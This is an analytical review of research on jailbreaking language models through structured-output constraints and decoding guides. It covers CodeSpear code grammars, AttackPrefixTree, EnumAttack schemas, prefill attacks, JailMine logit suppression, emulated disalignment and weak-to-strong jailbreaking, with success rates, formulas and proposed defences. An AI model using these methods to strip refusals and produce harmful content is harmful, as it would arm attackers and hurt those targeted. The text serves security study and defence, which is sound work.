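These corrections would not bring back a refusal, because a code grammar excludes prose, and masking and conditioning both give it a probability of zero. The corrections change how the decoder chooses among the remaining programs. For example, the earlier model with a 97% chance of refusing might usually break off after one code opening to explain in prose why it can't help, but usually finish the program after the other.

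| Opening | Probability without constraint | Chance of finishing as valid code | After masking | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code, then usually breaks off | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Code, then usually finishes | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

Under the mask, the model usually starts a program that it would otherwise have abandoned, and the decoding engine then prevents it from stopping partway. The resulting program could be harmful or incoherent. Conditioning on the constraint favors openings that lead to a finished program, so a decoder that conditions more accurately might help the attacker.

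Rejection sampling does have one advantage for the defender, in that it can take the attacker many attempts. In this example, only 1 unconstrained answer in 100 would be valid code, so an attacker would have to generate 100 answers, on average, to get one. If the model began such a program only once in a million attempts, rejection sampling would be impractical, but a mask would still produce a program on the first attempt.

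"I" and "Sorry" are both valid variable names in Python, so a mask that enforces Python syntax may let the model write the first word of a refusal and then block the second. The model then has to continue a program that begins with a variable called "Sorry". Sampling from the model's distribution conditioned on the whole output being valid Python would rarely produce that opening, because the model would almost never have turned it into a program on its own.

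### What CodeSpear did to ten models

Zhang, Lu and Li tested CodeSpear on five models they ran locally and five they accessed through commercial services. The local models were four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and Meta's LLaMA3-8B, all from 2024. The others were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, from 2025, and two 2026 models from the Chinese company MiniMax. None of the ten is among the strongest models of late 2026.

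The harmful requests were 182 malicious coding tasks from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench. The researchers left out versions that already contained a jailbreak, so that any increase would come from the grammar. They sent each request with and without a standard Python grammar, repeated the experiment three times and averaged the results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the responses.

The judge decided whether each answer's content was harmful, for the ASR, and whether its code did what was requested, for the malicious rate (MR). MR is the more demanding measure because code can have an obviously harmful purpose and still fail to carry out the request. The table gives the averages over both collections.

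| Models | ASR without grammar | ASR with grammar | MR without grammar | MR with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 54.92% | 81.82% | 36.61% | 54.58% |
| Five models through services | 22.00% | 67.39% | 11.04% | 36.62% |

When the grammar was applied to models reached through services, about two-thirds of the answers counted as harmful, but little more than a third did what the attacker wanted. The gap is widest on MalwareBench. With no attack, the judge rated 32% of GPT-5's answers as harmful but only 4% as carrying out the request, so many of the "successes" in the ASR baseline were of little practical use.

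MR, the stricter measure, also rose sharply, from an average of about 3% to 26% across the five service models on MalwareBench. The attack needed very few resources because it required no prompt search or further training. CodeJailbreaker, the strongest prompt-based attack in the comparison, disguises requests as notes about code changes. It reached an average ASR of 40% and an MR of 20% on the same five models.

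The attack did not require a Python grammar. The researchers also tried C++ and Java grammars on two of the Qwen models. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the attack success rate was well below 40% without a grammar and above 70% with the Python, C++ or Java grammar.

Zhang, Lu and Li suggest that CodeSpear does better than general-purpose jailbreaks partly because those jailbreaks make the model worse at writing code, while grammar constraints were designed to make it better. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) gives some independent support for this. It found that a constraint that fits the task improves code generation, and helps a small model, Gemma-2-2B, more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. Part of the rise in MR on the smaller models may therefore reflect better code as well as fewer refusals.

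### How well the premises hold

The results for individual models are a better test of the argument than the averages. The RMCBench figures below are ordered by how often each model gave harmful content without the grammar.

| Model | ASR without grammar | ASR with grammar | MR without grammar | MR with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 86% | 48% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64% | 81% | 46% | 68% |
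| LLaMA3-8B | 60% | 63% | 36% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60% | 93% | 46% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 55% | 26% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 28% | 53% | 27% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 27% | 83% | 23% | 62% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20% | 86% | 17% | 64% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15% | 85% | 13% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% | 66% | 14% | 32% |

The first premise is that an aligned model almost always refuses. This was clearly false of four of the local models, which produced harmful content for at least 60% of these requests with no attack. For those requests, the grammar had no refusal to remove. In the four models with the lowest baselines, the attack raised the rate of harmful responses by 51 to 70 percentage points. This is roughly what the argument predicts, although these models also had the most room to rise.

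LLaMA3-8B fits less well. Its ASR on RMCBench rose by only 3 points, even though about 40% of the requests had failed without the grammar. On MalwareBench its ASR rose from 49% to 70%, but its MR fell from 34% to 27%. With the grammar, more of its output looked harmful, but fewer of its programs did what was asked. The distortion from masking might be responsible, since a model pushed onto an unlikely path may write poor code, but the experiment didn't test this.

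The claim that a code grammar leaves no valid refusals is also too strong. Python allows comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, and a model could write its refusal in one. Zhang, Lu and Li acknowledge this possibility when they discuss how developers might train models to behave under a grammar. The grammar therefore blocks refusals in the form that models usually learn, but not all refusals.

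Under the grammar, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often wrote empty code, a Python statement that does nothing, which seems to have served as a fallback in place of a refusal. This goes against the premise that models haven't learned to behave safely in code, and it probably explains why the two had a lower ASR under the grammar than any of the other service models. A stricter grammar made the fallback less effective and raised GPT-5's ASR on RMCBench from 55% to 70%.

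Better evidence that alignment is tied to prose comes from an experiment that gave three models extra training to refuse malicious coding requests in ordinary sentences. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the training cut the average ASR from 28% to 5% without a grammar, but only from 83% to 77% under the grammar. It helped the other two models more under the grammar, cutting the ASR from 84% to 46% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67% to 47% for LLaMA3-8B. Learning to refuse in prose therefore gave some protection in code, though much less than when the models could write freely. The paper's proposed defence, CodeShield, instead trains models to write harmless code.

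The argument also assumes that the service applies the constraint even to refusals. Its second step fails if the service lets the model refuse outside the constraint, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with JSON schemas. In these tests, the attack success rate against GPT-5 rose on both collections despite any safeguards OpenAI applied.

The judge is another source of doubt. The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 87 of them for ASR and 85 for MR. An error rate of around 13% could not plausibly account for a rise of 45 points, but it could easily account for LLaMA3-8B's 3 points. A short program with a suspicious name and no working parts is harder to classify than a plain refusal, so the judge may well have made more mistakes on answers written under the grammar. We can't tell from the overall agreement rate whether those mistakes raised or lowered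 the ASR.

### Blocking refusals one phrase at a time

An earlier attack, AttackPrefixTree (APT), used constraints against refusals more directly. Li, Xiong and colleagues proposed it in February 2025 in *Exploiting Prefix-Tree in Structured Output Interfaces for Enhancing Jailbreak Attacking*. APT uses a regular expression to exclude answers that begin with known refusal phrases. When the model refuses with a different phrase, the attack excludes that phrase too and tries again. A separate model judges the partial answers and directs the search towards harmful ones.

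APT relies on the observations that aligned models refuse in a fairly limited set of phrases and seldom change course once they have begun to cooperate. Unlike CodeSpear, APT leaves prose available, so it can in principle produce harmful text of any kind. But it has to discover refusals one by one, and there are many ways to decline a request, whereas a code grammar excludes all prose refusals at once. Li, Xiong and colleagues report that their method becomes intolerably slow once the list of refusal phrases exceeds 30, and may cause the service to time out.

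The researchers tested APT on five open-weight models from 2023, in the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen families. They report average ASRs of 96% to 98% on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and 72% on HarmBench, whose requests are more varied. These rates were only two or three points higher than those of JailMine, an earlier attack that suppresses refusals by changing the logits directly. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is small and say their main contribution is showing that structured output could give an attacker similar power. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

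APT was also tested on two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When APT constrained the reasoning, every request succeeded. When it blocked refusals only in the final answer, the ASR was between 35% and 44%. This may be because a model that has already reasoned its way to a refusal is harder to divert, even if it can't use its usual words. This conclusion is tentative because the test covered only two small models.

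Researchers disagree about whether APT works on ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues, in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, call it "non-functional in practice". They say XGrammar and Outlines, the engines it supposedly uses, do not support negative lookahead, the regular-expression feature that excludes a phrase at the start of a text. Li, Xiong and colleagues say they ran their experiments with Outlines under the serving system vLLM, and they have released their code. Yet elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues cite APT as showing that attackers can exploit regular-expression constraints.

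The dispute is about particular software. A constraint that forbids a specific opening phrase is possible in principle, because a finite-state machine can recognise texts that don't begin with that phrase, but a given engine may not accept the usual notation for it. Checking the documentation for the versions that Li, Xiong and colleagues used, or rerunning their code, should settle the question.

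APT did much worse in a later test by Zhang, Lu and Li, who compared it and other attacks with CodeSpear, although the test doesn't settle the dispute. On the five service models, APT's average ASR was 27.74%, compared with 22.00% for no attack. On the five local models it averaged about 30%, well below the 55% with no attack. They say they followed the original paper's settings but don't explain how they got the constraint to run. They also tested only requests for malicious code, whereas APT's original tests covered many kinds of harmful content. It would be unwise to rely on the original figures of over 95% until someone reproduces them.

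### Schemas that suppress tool calls

Constraints can also remove an important option by accident. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe an agent that their company had deployed. It used an open-weight model that could call outside tools, such as a search engine, and had to return its answer in a JSON schema. With both features enabled, the model stopped calling tools, even when a task plainly required outside information. When the developers removed the schema and changed nothing else, the tool calls returned.

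Li, Zhang and Lv traced the problem to the mask. In the affected systems, the model had to begin a tool call with a special tag, which the mask blocked because it was not valid under the schema. Suppose a user asks for today's temperature in Oslo and the schema requires an object with a "temperature" field. The answer must begin with a brace, so the tag has a probability of zero. The model can't look up the weather but still has to put a number in the field. The result is valid JSON and looks like a normal answer, so the user may not realise the number is a guess.

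The researchers reproduced the effect in several families of open-weight models. They also propose a broader hypothesis that models faced with several requirements may prioritize satisfying the schema over taking an action. They present this as an interpretation, not an established mechanism. The hypothesis isn't needed where the mask makes the tag unreachable, because the model couldn't have called a tool whatever its priorities. Testing the hypothesis would require a system that describes the schema to the model without enforcing it.

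"Constraint tax" originally referred to a milder problem, the accuracy a model can lose when it has to follow a strict format. The loss of tool calls is closer to the loss of refusals, since in both cases the model could have produced the right output but the constraint made it invalid. Li, Zhang and Lv did not test refusals, but a developer who runs an open-weight model under a schema with no way to decline could remove them in the same way, without an attacker.

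Their remedy for the missing tool calls is to run the model twice. On the first pass, the model can use tools and has no schema to follow. On the second, it writes the final answer under the schema, using the information it gathered. This restored the tool calls and kept the output valid without retraining.

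## Constraints that write part of the answer

A code grammar limits the model's options but leaves the wording to the model, while a stricter constraint can supply some of the words itself. If a schema field allows only one string, the mask rules out everything else at each step, and the model writes that string however improbable it was. The model then generates the rest of its answer with that string in its context.

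Take the restaurant review whose headline can only be "The soup was cold". Suppose the prompt asks for a review of a popular café. Without a constraint, the model would write that headline once in 100,000 reviews, and one review in ten would be unfavourable. Write x for the prompt, f for the headline and c for the rest of the review. The probability of a complete review is then

p(f, c | x) = p(f | x) × p(c | x, f)

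Under the constraint, the first factor becomes 1 and the second stays as it was:

q(f, c | x) = 1 × p(c | x, f)

If the model follows that headline with an unfavourable body 95% of the time, 95% of the constrained reviews will be unfavourable, even though the constraint leaves the body as free text. The model could explain that the soup was gazpacho and the best in town, but it rarely will, because reviews that open with a complaint usually stay negative.

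The two factors correspond to the two stages that Zhang and colleagues distinguish in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*. Injection through the constraint sets the first factor to 1, and the second factor is the model's own continuation. They argue that safety alignment alone cannot stop such an attack, because the attack acts on decoding. This is clearly right about injection, since training cannot restore a token that the mask has removed, but less clearly right about continuation. A Python grammar excludes refusals in prose, but a free-text field has room for one, so the outcome depends on what the model has learned to do after words like the injected ones.

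### Why the first few words matter

Most safety training seems to affect mainly the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two aligned chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the unaligned base models behind them. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and moved through the answers one token at a time. At each position k they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the KL divergence:

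D(k) = Σ p_aligned(v | x, y) × log( p_aligned(v | x, y) / p_base(v | x, y) )

Here y is the harmful answer up to position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D(k) is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. D(k) was far higher over the first few tokens than later, so after the opening words of a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions differed little from those of a model with no safety training.

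Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. In the notation above, training has made p(f | x) very small for any compliant opening f but left p(c | x, f) much as it was. This is enough in ordinary use, because the product of the two is still very small. But a constraint that sets the first factor to 1 undoes the change that training made.

In a second experiment, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made it begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had no safety training, but it had learned from ordinary text how a refusal usually continues. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by training it to do little more than begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

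Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training goes no further than this. People who write example answers don't naturally write ones that start to help with something harmful and then switch to a refusal. When developers instead score the model's own answers, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one.

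### Prefilled answers

Like constraints, prefilling can set the first words of an answer. The customer writes the opening and the model continues it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this to developers as a way to skip preambles, enforce a format such as JSON, or keep a character consistent in role-play.

Prefilled words count as part of the prompt, so a prefill is not a guidance attack, but the distinction hardly matters for the continuation. The model computes the same logits from the same preceding text, whether a customer typed it or a mask forced it. Research on prefills is therefore good evidence about the second stage.

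In Qi and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer produced an attack success rate of 42%, and prefilling forty raised it only to 57%. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, as the shallow-alignment account predicts.

Open-weight models released since Llama 2 (2023) have much the same weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models from six providers, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The main test set was 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Among the large recent models the paper highlights, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for most of the others. Larger models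 were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

These figures are for a persistent attacker, because the researchers made five versions of each prefill and counted a success if any of them worked. When they counted a success if any of the 115 attempts per request worked, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. Some models also answered requests after repeated attempts with no prefill. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests at least once in 115 such attempts. However, the standard for harm was strict, because two judge models both had to rate an answer as seriously useful.

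The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model that did not comply with a quarter of the requests even when every prefill was available. Struppek and colleagues found that some reasoning models resist generic prefills but remain vulnerable to prefills written specifically for them.

### What a constraint can force that a prefill cannot

Unlike a prefill, which fixes only the start of an answer, a constraint stays active throughout and can also fix words in the middle or at the end. The café review could have four fields: the fixed headline about the soup, a free-text paragraph, a second fixed sentence reading "The service was no better", and another free-text paragraph. If the model used the first paragraph to praise the gazpacho, the second fixed sentence would steer the review back towards complaint.

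A constraint also controls when the answer may stop. A model normally ends its answer by producing an end-of-text token. After a prefilled opening, it can break off, write a one-line apology and produce that token. Under a schema, the engine masks the end-of-text token until the output is complete, so the model has to go on to the next required field. It still doesn't have to write anything useful, because it can usually close a free-text field after a few words or fill it with a refusal.

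Prefills have their own advantage in that they can contain any text in any form. A JSON schema wraps its fixed text in field names and quotation marks, which make the answer look less like natural prose and may themselves affect what the model writes next.

Anthropic removed prefilling in its Claude 4.6 models, which return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. Its migration guide suggests structured output as one of the replacements, which suits developers who used prefills only to get JSON. But Anthropic's structured output accepts choice lists, and a list with a single entry puts fixed words into an answer much as a prefill does. Removing prefills may therefore prevent fewer attacks than it first appears to.

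### EnumAttack without filters

Zhang and colleagues' simplest attack, EnumAttack, uses choice lists with only one entry. It is named after `enum`, the JSON Schema keyword that defines these lists. The lists contain the harmful request and an opening that agrees to help, so the model has to write both before it reaches a free-text field.

The attack was tested on five benchmarks: AdvBench (520 requests), SORRY-Bench (440), StrongREJECT (311), and JailbreakBench and HarmBench (100 each). Each request got one attempt, with no filter on the schema. The table gives averages across the benchmarks for models from 2024 and early 2025.

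| Model | ASR, ordinary prompt | ASR, EnumAttack | StrongREJECT score, EnumAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.3% | 98.1% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2% | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 22.2% | 97.4% | 73.7% |

The attack had an average ASR of 95.8% on the three hosted models, compared with about 21% for ordinary prompts. These averages weight each benchmark equally, so the 100 requests in HarmBench count as much as the 520 in AdvBench. The attack's lowest result was 81.2%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on StrongREJECT.

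The last column uses a stricter measure, which shares its name with one of the benchmarks. A judge rates how specific and how convincing each answer is, and the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague answer that doesn't refuse can count fully towards the ASR but earns a low score here.

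Four other open-weight models, Mistral Nemo, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had ASRs of 98.7% or more on AdvBench, with scores of around 95% to 98%. EnumAttack also worked across two grammar engines and two serving systems, so a flaw in one program is unlikely to explain its success.

The judge's ratings deserve some caution. GPT-4o was the judge, and without a schema it refused to rate over 20% of the answers because the material was too offensive. The researchers sensibly put the judge under a schema too, which prevented it from refusing. This showed again that a schema can suppress refusals, but it also removed the judge's means of signalling doubt. In one row of the table, GPT-4o was rating its own answers. Every answer under attack also contains the request and an eager opening sentence, both written by the attacker. These may make the judge more likely to rate the whole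 answer as harmful, though this should matter less for a score that depends on specific detail.

The comparison with ordinary prompts may also exaggerate how much alignment the attack overcame in GPT-4o. On AdvBench, 489 of the 520 ordinary prompts got short, nearly identical refusals, which Zhang and colleagues suspect came from a separate filter rather than the model. If so, GPT-4o's baseline ASR is low partly because of a filter that EnumAttack avoided, and we can't tell from the ASR how the model would have responded without that filter. Phi-3.5-MoE gives a clearer comparison because the researchers ran it on their own server, and its ASR still rose from 22% to 97%.

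### Token probabilities in Phi-3.5-MoE

Phi-3.5-MoE, an open-weight model from Microsoft, gave the least harmful answers of the models in the table, even though it seldom refused outright. Zhang and colleagues examined the probabilities behind its answers using beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once. They sorted the resulting tokens into refusals, safe text, weakly harmful text and strongly harmful text, then strengthened the attack step by step.

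| Setting | How the model was most likely to continue |
|---|---|
| Harmful request as an ordinary prompt | Refusal, with nearly all of the probability |
| Affirmative opening added | Almost unchanged |
| JSON format required | Refusal, with about half its earlier probability |
| EnumAttack | No direct refusals, but safe text still quite probable |
| EnumAttack with a harmless system prompt | Harmful text |
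| EnumAttack with forced text from another model | Strongly harmful text in all five leading continuations |

In the last setting, Chain EnumAttack, Zhang and colleagues first obtained a harmful answer from GPT-4o and then forced Phi-3.5-MoE to write part of it. GPT-4o served as the weaker model because it resisted EnumAttack less than Phi did. Across the five benchmarks, the chained attack raised Phi's ASR only slightly, from 97.4% to 99.6%, but raised its StrongREJECT score from 73.7% to 83.0%.

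The case study suggests that a model's tendency to continue forced text is a matter of degree. After EnumAttack had removed every direct refusal, Phi still gave safe text a substantial probability, and overcoming that took more forced text or a change to the system prompt. Phi's alignment was therefore not completely shallow, because some of it remained after the forced sentence.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Phi's lower scores to deeper alignment. This is plausible, but they had no version of Phi with shallower training to compare it with. A less capable model might also score lower because its harmful answers are less specific. But Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 95.1% on AdvBench and Phi scored 76.9%, so that explanation looks weaker. The improvement under Chain EnumAttack is harder to interpret, because some of the extra detail may have come from GPT-4o's text and not from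 Phi.

Evidence from one model can show that resistance after forced words is possible, but not how common it is or how much training it takes to produce. The analysis also covers only the start of the continuation, and a safe opening sentence could still lead to harmful text later.

### Whether alignment can stop the continuation

If continuation depends on training, different training should change it. Qi and colleagues tested this by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of harmful answers that give way to refusals. The refusal came at the very start in half of the training draws and after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text in the rest. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The table shows the ASR for prefills of different lengths.

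| Model | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Retraining reduced the model's performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. In a standard comparison against an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the original model's answers 51.8% of the time and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time. Retraining also lowered the ASR of attacks that vary the sampling settings from 55% to 11% on the same group's harmful requests.

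*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect in three models trained with a different method. The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The paper measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0 under the new method and 3.3 under standard DPO. The paper attributes the models' better resistance to prefills to this deeper suppression.

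Some evidence also suggests that a model retains useful information about harm while it continues a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model computes its logits. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless cases more easily as a harmful answer grew longer, but the separation was clear only when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer. So a model may continue a harmful answer without using the information about harm that is present in its hidden states.

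These results count against the strongest reading of Zhang and colleagues' claim. Alignment can't prevent injection, but it can make harmful continuation much less likely, and a few hundred examples were enough to do this in Qi and colleagues' experiment. The claim is better supported if it refers to alignment as developers had mostly practised it, since both EnumAttack and the prefill attacks succeeded on nearly everything they were tried on.

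A constraint may still be a harder test than a prefill, because the model has to recover after every piece of forced text, not just the first. Suppose it recovers 95% of the time and a schema contains five fixed sentences, each followed by free text. If the recoveries were independent, the model would get through the whole answer safely only 77% of the time. In practice they wouldn't be, and a refusal in an early field might well make the next one easier. Qi and colleagues tested only forced openings, but Zhang and colleagues tested one training-based defence, Circuit Breakers, and report that their more elaborate attack, DictAttack, remained effective against it on many models.

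### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested no models from 2026 and no Claude models, which have since gained a schema interface. CodeSpear succeeded on two 2026 models from MiniMax, but its results provide evidence about missing refusals and very little about forced text.

The closest results for more recent American models come from a self-published source. Failure First's *The Format-Lock Paradox* (2026) compared harmful requests for prose with similar requests for structured data. The ASR was higher for structured data, rising from about 4% to 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 9% to 47% for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 2% to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash. The experiment appears to have requested structure only in the prompt, with no mask to enforce it, which would make this a prompt jailbreak. Failure First suggests that following a format and declining harmful requests are partly separate skills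 that compete for control of the output. If so, a schema might weaken refusals even before it forces any words, as the JSON format did in Phi-3.5-MoE. Establishing this would take a better-documented experiment.

The older results on hosted models may also no longer hold. Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the problem in early 2025 but warn that they can't see what either company has changed since, so a particular service may still be vulnerable. A provider's later fixes don't change open weights that people have already downloaded, such as a 2024 copy of Phi-3.5-MoE.

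## Guides that shift the model's probabilities

Unlike a mask, a guide does not forbid any tokens, so a guided model can still refuse. The attacker tries to make refusal very unlikely without degrading the rest of the answer.

### The guidance formula

A common kind of guide consists of two small models that are alike except that one has a tendency the other lacks, such as writing casually. At each step, the large model under attack (the target) and both small models read the same text x. Write p for the target's probabilities, a for those of the small model with the tendency, and b for those of the small model without it. The guided distribution g is

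g(v | x) = p(v | x) × ( a(v | x) / b(v | x) )^α / Z

where Z is the sum of the same product over every token in the vocabulary, so that the new probabilities add up to one. The power α sets the strength of the guide, and at zero the guide does nothing. All three models need the same vocabulary, or v would not mean the same token in each.

Suppose the target is starting a letter and the only two openings are "Dear" and "Hey".

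| Opening | Target | Casual small model | Formal small model | Ratio | Guided, power 1 | Guided, power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Hey | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

At power 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Their sum is 0.625, so "Hey" gets a probability of 0.4 / 0.625 = 0.64. Each further unit of power multiplies the odds of "Hey" by 16, but no finite power raises its probability to one. A power of −1 lowers the probability of "Hey" to about 0.7%.

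Where the two small models agree, the ratio is 1 and the target's odds stay the same. If the letter is about a meeting in Lisbon, and both small models give "Lisbon" the same probability, the guide has no effect on whether the target names the right city. The small models supply the tone, while most of the content comes from the target. An attacker can therefore use a guide that contains little information about the subject of the request.

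In logarithms, the formula adds a bias of α × (log a − log b) to each token's log-probability. Other guides calculate the bias differently, but the decoder uses it in the same way. A mask is the extreme case, in which the bias is minus infinity for every forbidden token and zero for the rest.

### The same formula used for safety

Researchers first used this algebra to improve text. *DExperts* (2021), the detoxification method mentioned earlier, adds α × (z⁺ − z⁻) to a model's logits, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the expert and the anti-expert. This is the formula above written in logits. *DExperts* also uses it to control sentiment. Contrastive decoding uses only one small model and divides the large model's probabilities by a power of the small model's. This favours tokens to which the large model gives a much higher probability than the small one does.

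Another early use explicitly targeted safety alignment. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, describe a 2023 method called emulated fine-tuning, which guided a larger base model using the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model, and Llama-2-7B, its base model. The larger model then behaved much as if it had been aligned. An attacker can swap the two small models to push a large aligned model away from alignment. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) do essentially this in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, with a small model they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

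| Method | Model being guided | Numerator (a) | Denominator (b) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | A language model | Expert on desired text | Anti-expert on undesired text | Less toxic text |
| Emulated fine-tuning | Large base model | Small aligned model | Small base model | Safer answers |
| Weak-to-strong jailbreaking | Large aligned model | Small unsafe model | Small aligned model | Harmful answers |
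| Emulated disalignment | Base model | The same base model | Its aligned version | Harmful answers |

The first two methods differ from the last two only in the choice of models. Papers on decoding-time safety have acknowledged the problem. *DeAL* (2024), which proposes a way to enforce alignment during decoding, describes fine-tuned alignment as "a cloak" that decoding can violate. It adds that no provider at the time gave customers full access to the logits, but that doing so would expose the provider to attack. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) accepts that methods of this kind could enforce biased preferences or make misleading text more persuasive.

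### Early attacks with full control of decoding

The earliest attacks of this kind forced the model to output certain tokens. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) introduced enforced decoding, in which the attacker intervenes directly in how an open-weight model generates its answer. The paper reports that this made four aligned models produce harmful or biased content, and even private data, without heavy computation or carefully designed prompts.

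*Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) automated the process with a tool called JailMine, later renamed VulMine. The tool forces an opening that agrees to the request, blocks known refusals for a short stretch, and then lets the model continue on its own. It forces and blocks tokens by setting their logits to plus or minus infinity, so it is closer to a hard constraint than a soft guide. It averaged a 95.65% attack success rate on a subset of AdvBench across five open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

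Forcing only the opening of the answer was much less effective. In a preliminary test on JailbreakBench, Li, Liu and colleagues found that forcing a complete sentence of agreement raised the average share of harmful answers from 6% to 31%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share rose only from zero to 9%, although JailMine later reached 96% on the same model with different requests. Much of JailMine's improvement probably comes from blocking refusals after the opening and from trying several variants, since a single harmful answer counts as a success.

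Li, Liu and colleagues also describe a hypothetical way such an attack could spread. Someone could add a small patch to an open-weight model's decoding software and republish the package as an improved version. The weights would be unchanged, and the patch would act only on certain prompts. Developers who built on the package would inherit the harmful behaviour, as they would with a tampered chat template.

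### Emulated disalignment

Zhou and colleagues derived their attack from a standard account of alignment. On this account, training gives each answer y a reward r, and searches for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model. The solution is

aligned(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) )

where ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the base probabilities and taking logarithms gives the reward:

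r(x, y) = log( aligned(y | x) / base(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

Anyone with both models can therefore recover the reward without seeing the developer's training data. To reverse the alignment, the attacker replaces r with −αr, which gives

g(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) × ( base(y | x) / aligned(y | x) )^α

The formula is exact for whole answers, but a decoder chooses one token at a time, so Zhou and colleagues apply it to each token as an approximation.

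Oddly, under this formula, stronger alignment gives the attacker more to reverse. Suppose a base model opens letters with "Dear" or "Hey" equally often, and further training raises the probability of "Dear" to 0.9. Reversing this at power 1 gives "Hey" a probability of 0.9. If training had raised "Dear" to 0.99, "Hey" would get 0.99.

The experiments used four pairs of models, from the Llama-1, Llama-2, Mistral and Alpaca families. Emulated disalignment produced the highest rate of harmful answers in 43 of 48 comparisons. For the Llama-2 pair, its average was 37%, compared with 21% for the base model under a malicious system prompt and 2% for the aligned model under such a prompt. (The averages are fairly low partly because half of the comparisons used harmless questions.)

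However, the guided model was a base model, which had no safety alignment to overcome. Zhou and colleagues say their method should be seen as making base models more harmful, which goes beyond jailbreaking their aligned versions. The method also needs the full probabilities of both the base and aligned models, so it applies mainly where a developer has released the two together.

### Weak-to-strong jailbreaking

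Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which first circulated in January 2024, attacks an aligned model, which in the main experiment was Llama-2-70B-Chat. The two small models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and a copy that Zhao and colleagues had fine-tuned on harmful questions and answers. With a power of 1.5, the target's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.2% to 99.2% on AdvBench and from 0% to 100% on MaliciousInstruct.

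The main claim is an ASR above 99% on five models from three organisations. But three of the five often complied without any attack, with AdvBench baselines of 68% for Baichuan2-13B, 85% for Vicuna-13B and 92% for InternLM-20B. The evidence for the attack therefore comes mostly from the two Llama 2 models, which date from 2023.

The small unsafe model alone already had an ASR of 96.5% on AdvBench, so the large model added little to the rate of compliance. However, GPT-4 rated the guided 70B model's answers as more harmful, with an average score of 4.07, compared with 3.47 for the small model and 1.00 for the 70B model with no attack. One would expect this if the small model gets the large one past a refusal and the answer then draws on the large model's knowledge.

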